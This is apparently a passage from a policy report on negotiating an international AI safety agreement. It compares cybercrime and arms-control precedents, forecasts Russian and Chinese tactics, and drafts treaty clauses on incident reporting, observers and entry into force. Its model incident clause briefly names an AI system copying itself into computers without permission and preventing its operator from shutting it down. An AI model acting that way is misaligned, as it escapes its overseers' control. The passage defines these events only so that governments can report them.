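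Trump and Xi reached this understanding in the same week that American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States seems willing to accept a vague promise from its main rival on a subject where it refuses a treaty with 127 other countries. So its refusal at the UN is weak evidence about what it would agree to with China in private, and the same may be true of China's refusals.

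Nuclear arms control offers a less hopeful comparison. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 (Croucher 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. It could make the same argument about AI, where the United States has about five times its computing power. China would probably refuse a freeze at current levels because it would lock in the American lead. A ceiling below what both countries have already built, as in Scher's draft, would remove that lead, giving the United States the stronger reason to refuse.

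### Where the cybercrime record helps

The internet and cybercrime precedents are most useful for the parts of an AI safety agreement that would need many governments, while arms control precedents are more useful for the parts that would bind a few.

| Part of an agreement | Better precedent | How much the internet and cybercrime record helps |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, voting rule, observers | Cybercrime, ITU, weapons talks | A great deal |
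| Which harms the tests must cover | Code of conduct, cybercrime | A great deal; Russia and China have asked for content rules in nearly every text |
| Police and monitoring powers at home | Cybercrime | A great deal; safeguards there depend on each state's own law |
| Money and technology for poorer states | Cybercrime, Chemical Weapons Convention | A fair amount |
| Incident reports | Nuclear accidents | A little |
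| Limit on training | Missile and non-proliferation treaties | Hardly at all |
| Chip register and inspectors | IAEA, chemical and biological weapons | Hardly at all, except on sovereignty |

Incident reporting is the most uncertain part of an AI safety agreement. The cybercrime convention's round-the-clock contact offices deal with criminals, and a government is usually happy to report someone else's crime. Chernobyl is a closer precedent because the Soviet government had to report its own failure. It said nothing publicly for two days in April 1986, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later it signed a convention that obliges states to notify others of a nuclear accident. So an authoritarian government can accept a reporting duty after a disaster it could not hide. But an AI failure inside a company or an army would not release radiation that other countries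 could detect, and their governments may never learn about it.

Both sets of precedents could apply to the same agreement. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the core of the non-proliferation treaty, they still needed other countries to join, so they took the text to the General Assembly, which endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. States without nuclear weapons used that stage to get promises of peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. An AI agreement that began between Washington and Beijing would probably have to go through something similar, because a limit would do little if a company could move its data centre to a country that never signed. At that stage the swing states would again have votes and demands. Russia, which would have had no part in the bargain between the two countries, could speak and propose changes, and it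 has forty years of practice at amending other countries' drafts.

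## What should negotiators of an AI safety agreement expect, and which treaty terms would help?

Russia and China will probably use most of the methods they used on cybercrime and the internet in any wide negotiation on AI safety. Negotiators can prepare for many of these through the mandate, the voting rule and the wording of clauses. Some of these protections would make it harder to persuade China or the United States to join, and a limit on the most capable AI systems would do little without both countries.

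### Eight predictions

The predictions assume that governments begin multilateral talks on an AI safety agreement by about 2030 and that Russia and China take part. The percentages are judgements based on a small record in which Russia wrote most of the proposals, so they could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

| What to expect, in order | Precedent | Chance | What would show it wrong |
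|---|---|---|---|
| Russia or China circulates a full rival draft by the end of the first negotiating session | Russia's cybercrime draft of 2017 | 75% | The session ends without a complete text from either |
| Both press for a forum with one vote per state | Russia's choice of the General Assembly for cybercrime | 80% | Either accepts talks by invitation without asking for a UN mandate |
| One of them proposes a definition of harm that takes in content | The 2011 code of conduct | 80% | Neither's written proposals mention false information, public opinion or social stability |
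| One of them proposes a sovereignty clause that limits inspections | Russia's campaign against Article 32 of the Budapest Convention | 90% | Both accept foreign inspectors with no right to turn them away |
| China or the G77 asks for technology and an end to export controls | China's 2023 AI initiative | 85% | No written proposal mentions export controls |
| Russia seeks a right for any one state to exclude an outside organisation | The observer disputes of 2021 and 2026 | 85% | Russia agrees to let a vote decide |
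| A government forces votes on deleting rights language in the last session | Iran's votes in 2024 | 45% | Delegates adopt the text without such a vote |
| A state that lost on content proposes a protocol within two years of adoption | Russia's protocol draft of June 2026 | 70% | Two years pass without one |

Russia treats the cybercrime talks as a model. Pavlova and colleagues report that in March 2023 the Russian delegation recalled that a small group of states had once opposed a cybercrime convention too, and predicted that the dispute over information security would develop the same way.

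Negotiators may see the first evidence of how these states will approach an AI safety agreement before any talks on one begin. Pavlova and colleagues think it highly likely that Russia and others will propose AI provisions in the January 2027 talks on a cybercrime protocol, partly to gauge support for treaty proposals on AI "safety". A rival draft AI treaty would matter even if most governments disliked it, because Russia's persistence produced a cybercrime convention even though little of its own draft survived. On information security, Pavlova and colleagues advise Western governments to stop leaving Russia with the only proposal and to write an alternative with developing states, ideally with those states in the lead. The same approach would suit AI.

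Russia's choice of forum will probably depend on what is at stake. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reported that in 2021 Russia wanted the UN General Assembly to run the cybercrime talks from New York mainly so that a majority could take decisions. In the autonomous weapons talks, Russia relies on consensus. It may therefore ask for majority voting to start AI talks and for consensus on anything that would bind its armed forces. China's choice is harder to predict because it also has its own organisation in Shanghai and a direct channel to Washington.

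The sovereignty clause has the highest figure because the wording already exists. Article 5 of the cybercrime convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), bars a state from performing in another's territory any function "reserved exclusively for the authorities of that other State by its domestic law". The 2000 UN convention against organised crime contains the same sentence, so it would look routine in a new draft. In an AI treaty, a government could pass a law reserving entry to data centres for its own officials and then argue that the clause protects it from inspectors. Drafters who keep the sentence should add "except as this Agreement provides".

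The forecast that authoritarian states will force late votes on rights is the weakest. Iran lost every vote it called in 2024 to delete rights language and signed the convention anyway, and an agreement about chips and training runs may contain little such language.

The United States would create difficulties too. Under its present policy, it would very probably (about 85 per cent) vote against a UN mandate to negotiate limits, as it voted against the UN's scientific panel. It might also welcome the sovereignty clause, since most of the largest AI data centres are American.

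### What 79 votes can do

Russia's side won 79 votes on cybercrime in December 2019, or 57 per cent of those cast, by the count in CircleID's *U.N. Approves Resolution to Combat Cybercrime Despite Opposition* (2019). It won 79 again on AI in November 2026, or 58 per cent, by EconoTimes's count. Either share would be enough to launch a negotiation under a simple-majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

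A proposal reaches two-thirds when it has at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. The table shows how far short of two-thirds Russia's side would have been if only one group of states had changed its vote.

| | Cybercrime, December 2019 | AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, abstained | 79, 60, 33 | 79, 57, 47 |
| Opponents who would have had to vote yes | 14 | 12 |
| Opponents who would have had to abstain | 21 | 18 |
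| Abstainers who would have had to vote yes | 41, but only 33 abstained | 35 |

In 2019 Russia would have fallen short of two-thirds even if every abstainer had voted with it. In 2026 it would have needed three-quarters of the abstainers to reach two-thirds. The AI resolution asked for much less than a treaty, so a request for binding rules would probably do worse.

The two-thirds rule would also restrain supporters of strict limits. In 2021, 88 states voted for the rule and 42 voted against it. If the same 42 opposed a text, it would need 84 votes in favour. An inspection clause would therefore have very little support to spare, particularly if the United States joined the opponents.

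The 2021 two-thirds rule also leaves out the UN General Assembly's own decisions on a draft treaty. In resolution 75/282, the Assembly applied the rule only to "all decisions of the Committee on substantive matters", so it could in principle amend the committee's draft by simple majority before adopting it. Nobody tried this with the cybercrime convention, but an AI mandate could rule it out by sending the draft to a diplomatic conference, where a two-thirds majority is the default.

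The choice of officers also matters, because they decide when efforts at consensus have failed. The cybercrime committee had 15 officers, including a Russian, a Chinese and an American. States that want a two-thirds rule should write it into the resolution that opens the talks. They won the rule after that stage in 2021, but they should not count on doing so again.

### Which ratifications should bring the treaty into force?

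The cybercrime convention takes effect once any 40 states ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the treaty's text.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty-five have done so, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports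 that the UN's disarmament chief was still warning in the summer of 2026 that a return to testing by one state could lead others to test.

A third possibility is to count computing power, as the copper group counted trade. With the United States holding about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, the three rules work like this:

| Rule | If the United States stays out | If China stays out |
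|---|---|---|
| Any 40 states | In force, with about 75% of the computing power outside it | In force, with about 15% outside it |
| A named list that includes both | In force for nobody | In force for nobody |
| States with 80% of the computing power | In force for nobody | Can take effect if nearly all the others join |

If an agreement took effect once 40 states had ratified it, it could do so without the United States and China, but its members would together hold at most about a tenth of the world's computing power. Requiring ratification by states that hold more than 85 per cent of that computing power would make both countries necessary without naming either. Governments would then have to agree on how to measure each state's share, which changes every year and which companies have reasons to hide.

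Requiring every state on a named list to ratify a treaty before it takes effect protects each listed state from being bound while a rival is not. But it also lets any listed government hold up the whole treaty, including governments with little to do with its subject. A short list would reduce this problem. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty needed ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it took effect less than two years after it opened for signature. It did so without China, which joined in 1992.

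An AI safety agreement could set different conditions for different parts to take effect. Incident reports and shared testing methods are useful even among a few states, so they could begin once any 40 states, or fewer, had ratified. The limit on training would take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified. The risk is that governments would accept the easy part, claim credit for it and never bring the limit into force.

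States can prepare for a treaty while they wait for it to take effect. The states that signed the test ban set up a commission in November 1996 to do this, including preparing the system for checking compliance. The commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, although on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Signatories of an AI agreement could start a chip register and train inspectors before the limit took effect.

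### A clause on reporting AI incidents

Suppose delegates want governments to tell each other about serious AI failures, and someone drafts this:

> Each Party shall promptly notify the other Parties of any serious incident involving an AI system that harms or may harm life, critical infrastructure, public security or social stability, and shall cooperate with affected Parties to prevent its recurrence.

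If a treaty requires states to prevent repeat incidents, and defines an incident as any event that involves an AI system and may harm social stability, a government can use it against political speech even though the text never mentions speech. Suppose people in Country A use a chatbot run by a company in Country B to write leaflets against A's government, and the leaflets bring crowds into the streets. A can call this an incident and ask B to prevent a recurrence by making the company refuse such requests or hand over the users' names. A government that wanted to be certain the treaty covered such cases could propose adding "including through the spread of false information", and would find support among developing countries that worry about disinformation for other reasons.

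Deleting "social stability" would not be enough, because some governments count criticism of the state as a threat to public security. Western definitions can also be open-ended. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes any malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If a delegation borrowed that definition and replaced EU law with national law, each government would decide for itself what counted as an incident.

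This redraft is harder to stretch:

> 1. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system:
>
> (a) enters another person's computer system, or copies itself to one, without permission;
>
> (b) prevents its operator from shutting it down;
>
> (c) substantially helps a person make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; or
>
> (d) directly causes a death, a serious injury or the failure of an essential service.
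>
> 2. Opinions or information that a system conveys to the public do not make an event an incident, whatever their effect on public opinion or public order.
>
> 3. Each Party shall notify the secretariat within 72 hours of learning of an incident in a system that a person on its territory develops or operates.
>
> 4. A notification shall describe the system and the failure, and shall not identify users. Parties may use it only to prevent or investigate AI incidents.
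>
> 5. This article does not oblige a Party to remove content, identify a user or restrict speech.

Paragraph 1 lists physical or technical events that an engineer could confirm. The alternative wording "acts against its developer's instructions" would also have covered what an AI system says, because a Chinese chatbot that discussed a banned subject would be disobeying its developer.

Paragraph 3 limits each government to reporting on systems in its own territory, so A could not file a complaint about B's chatbot. Paragraph 4 adapts a rule in Article 40 of the cybercrime convention that requires a state to get the sender's consent before using evidence for a purpose other than the one it was sent for.

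Supporters of the redraft could also cite the cybercrime convention as a precedent. Article 2 defines an emergency as a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person", which covers danger to people but not to the state. Russia and China both joined the consensus on the text.

The redraft has gaps. A government could argue that an AI agent that got around its national firewall had entered a computer system without permission. The clause also leaves out harms that many democracies care about, such as automated campaigns to manipulate an election, mass fraud and fake sexual images. Governments would have to deal with those elsewhere, and some will object to a safety agreement that ignores the AI problems their voters complain about. Better wording also cannot make a government report a failure that nobody outside can see.

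### A small first group or universal membership

The United States, China and the few states that supply chips and chip-making machines could begin with an agreement among themselves. This would avoid the Assembly's majorities, the dispute over observers and most of the demands about content. But it would create the kind of resentment that the Budapest Convention did, and data centres could move to countries that had not agreed to the rules.

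Admitting any state that accepts the inspections, without the veto over newcomers that the Budapest Convention gives its existing parties, would reduce the resentment. The founders of an AI agreement would then have to decide how much power newcomers get over amendments, because sixty new parties could outvote the two states with nearly all the computing power. Requiring a two-thirds majority that includes both the United States and China would prevent this, but other members would resent the two states' power to block amendments, as many states resent the permanent members' veto in the Security Council.

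Starting with a small agreement need not prevent a wider treaty later. Of the 72 countries that signed the cybercrime convention in Hanoi, 32 already belonged to the Budapest Convention, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*.

### Narrow scope, and who can widen it

An agreement limited to loss of control and weapons of mass destruction gives governments the fewest openings to introduce content rules, but it also gives many of them little reason to join. A country with no AI industry, for example, gains nothing visible from a cap on training runs in the United States.

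A closed list of dangers may also become outdated quickly. Drafters could keep the definitions in the main text, where they are hard to change, and put numbers such as the training limit in a technical annex that a committee can update. Those who had failed to change the main text would then try to do so through the annex, so the annex procedure should cover only measurements.

The cybercrime convention shows why the rules on protocols need as much care as those on amendments. No state may propose an amendment until five years after the convention takes effect, but a protocol needs only 60 parties and has no waiting period. A state that wants new crimes will therefore choose a protocol. An AI agreement could apply the same waiting period to both and require a very high majority for either to widen the definition of harm. These limits would also delay useful additions, including rules on dangers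 that nobody foresaw.

### Grounds for refusal

The blogger facing prosecution in an earlier example was protected mainly because the state receiving the request could refuse it on many grounds. The same freedom to refuse would ruin an inspection system, because almost any government could say that a visit to its largest data centre threatened its security or other essential interests.

The agreement should set different rules for refusing requests about people and requests to inspect chips. A state should have broad grounds to refuse requests about people, such as those for users' messages or researchers' names, and should be required to refuse when it suspects political persecution. It should have only narrow grounds to refuse access to chips, and should face consequences for refusing. A state that turned inspectors away could be required to give reasons and offer other proof of compliance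 within a fixed number of days. If it failed to do so, the other parties could suspend their own limits.

The separation would not be complete. Scher's draft relies partly on interviews with researchers, so protecting them strongly would weaken one of the best ways to find a hidden project. The United States may also reject narrow grounds for refusing inspectors, since its law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection.

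### The status of observers

Article 57 of the cybercrime convention left the admission of observers for the Conference of the States Parties to decide later, and the January 2026 session failed over that issue. Negotiators of an AI agreement should settle the rules for admitting observers in the resolution that opens the talks, and again in the treaty.

The 2021 terms are a reasonable model. The committee, not any single state, made the final decision on excluding an organisation, and any state could ask for the general reasons behind an objection, which the UN's permanent cybersecurity forum does not require. Just Security suggested that states might call a vote on participation in the cybercrime conference, and they might win it, given the 82 to 33 result in 2021.

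Raising the question of observers early might delay the talks by months, and some governments could refuse to start. Supporters could offer closed meetings on chips and military matters in return. They could also rely less on observers by creating a technical body of independent experts inside the agreement, like the UN's scientific panel, though governments would then fight over the appointments.

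### Capacity building as a bargain

The cybercrime convention promises poorer states a great deal, but in weak terms. Under Article 54 parties "shall consider" voluntary ways of contributing money, and under Article 56 they need only "endeavour" to pay into a UN account. Little money has followed, which may be one reason so few governments have ratified the convention.

An AI agreement could make contributions compulsory and pay a fixed sum to each state that ratifies it and opens its data centres. The 2021 cybercrime resolution only urged states to contribute. An AI agreement should also pay for delegates' travel, which is among the cheapest ways to win goodwill in a negotiation. Travel costs led Zambia to abstain on Russia's AI resolution.

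Sending chips abroad would be a riskier incentive, because each new data centre is another place to inspect. Rich countries could instead offer computing time in centres that inspectors already monitor. Many governments would see this as continued dependence, and China could promise them hardware of their own. The American government would probably refuse to discuss export controls in a UN forum, but it might offer Beijing looser controls in exchange for inspections. If China later left the agreement, the United States could not easily recover the advantage it had given up.

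### When protective wording drives states away

Such careful drafting treats the states whose consent is needed as opponents, and they will notice. China regards control of content as part of AI safety, so it may see a paragraph that excludes political speech as an accusation. If China stayed out over that paragraph, the agreement would protect a principle but fail to impose its intended limit.

A clause meant to bring every important state into a treaty can help drive one away, as happened with the nuclear test ban treaty. India objected partly because the treaty could not take effect without India's own ratification. India called the clause unprecedented and contrary to customary law, according to UNODA, and also complained that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. India's absence has helped keep the treaty out of force.

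The cybercrime convention is evidence for the opposite view. Russia and China signed it on the first day, although it left out the content crimes they had wanted. But the convention requires little of them, and Russia could expect another chance to add those crimes through the protocol. An AI safety agreement that sent inspectors into Chinese data centres would already require much more, and China might not tolerate an additional irritation.

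Negotiators can reduce the problem by protecting speech through definitions rather than declarations where possible. In the redrafted incident clause, the list of technical events in paragraph 1 provides most of the protection. If China refused paragraph 2, on opinions and information, the others could drop it and the clause would still be hard to use against a dissident, provided they kept the limits on users' names and on removing content. Dropping the list in exchange for paragraph 2 would be a bad trade, because a general statement about speech is easier to interpret away than a closed list.

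How much negotiators should concede also depends on which country is asking. A limit on training needs the consent of both China and the United States, which is a reason to let both keep some control over how inspectors handle company and military secrets. Russia builds none of the leading models, so an agreement could survive without it, although Russia could then shelter prohibited work or supply chips to others. Negotiators therefore have little reason to accept a content clause to keep Russia in. They might have to consider the clause more seriously if China made it a condition for accepting inspectors.
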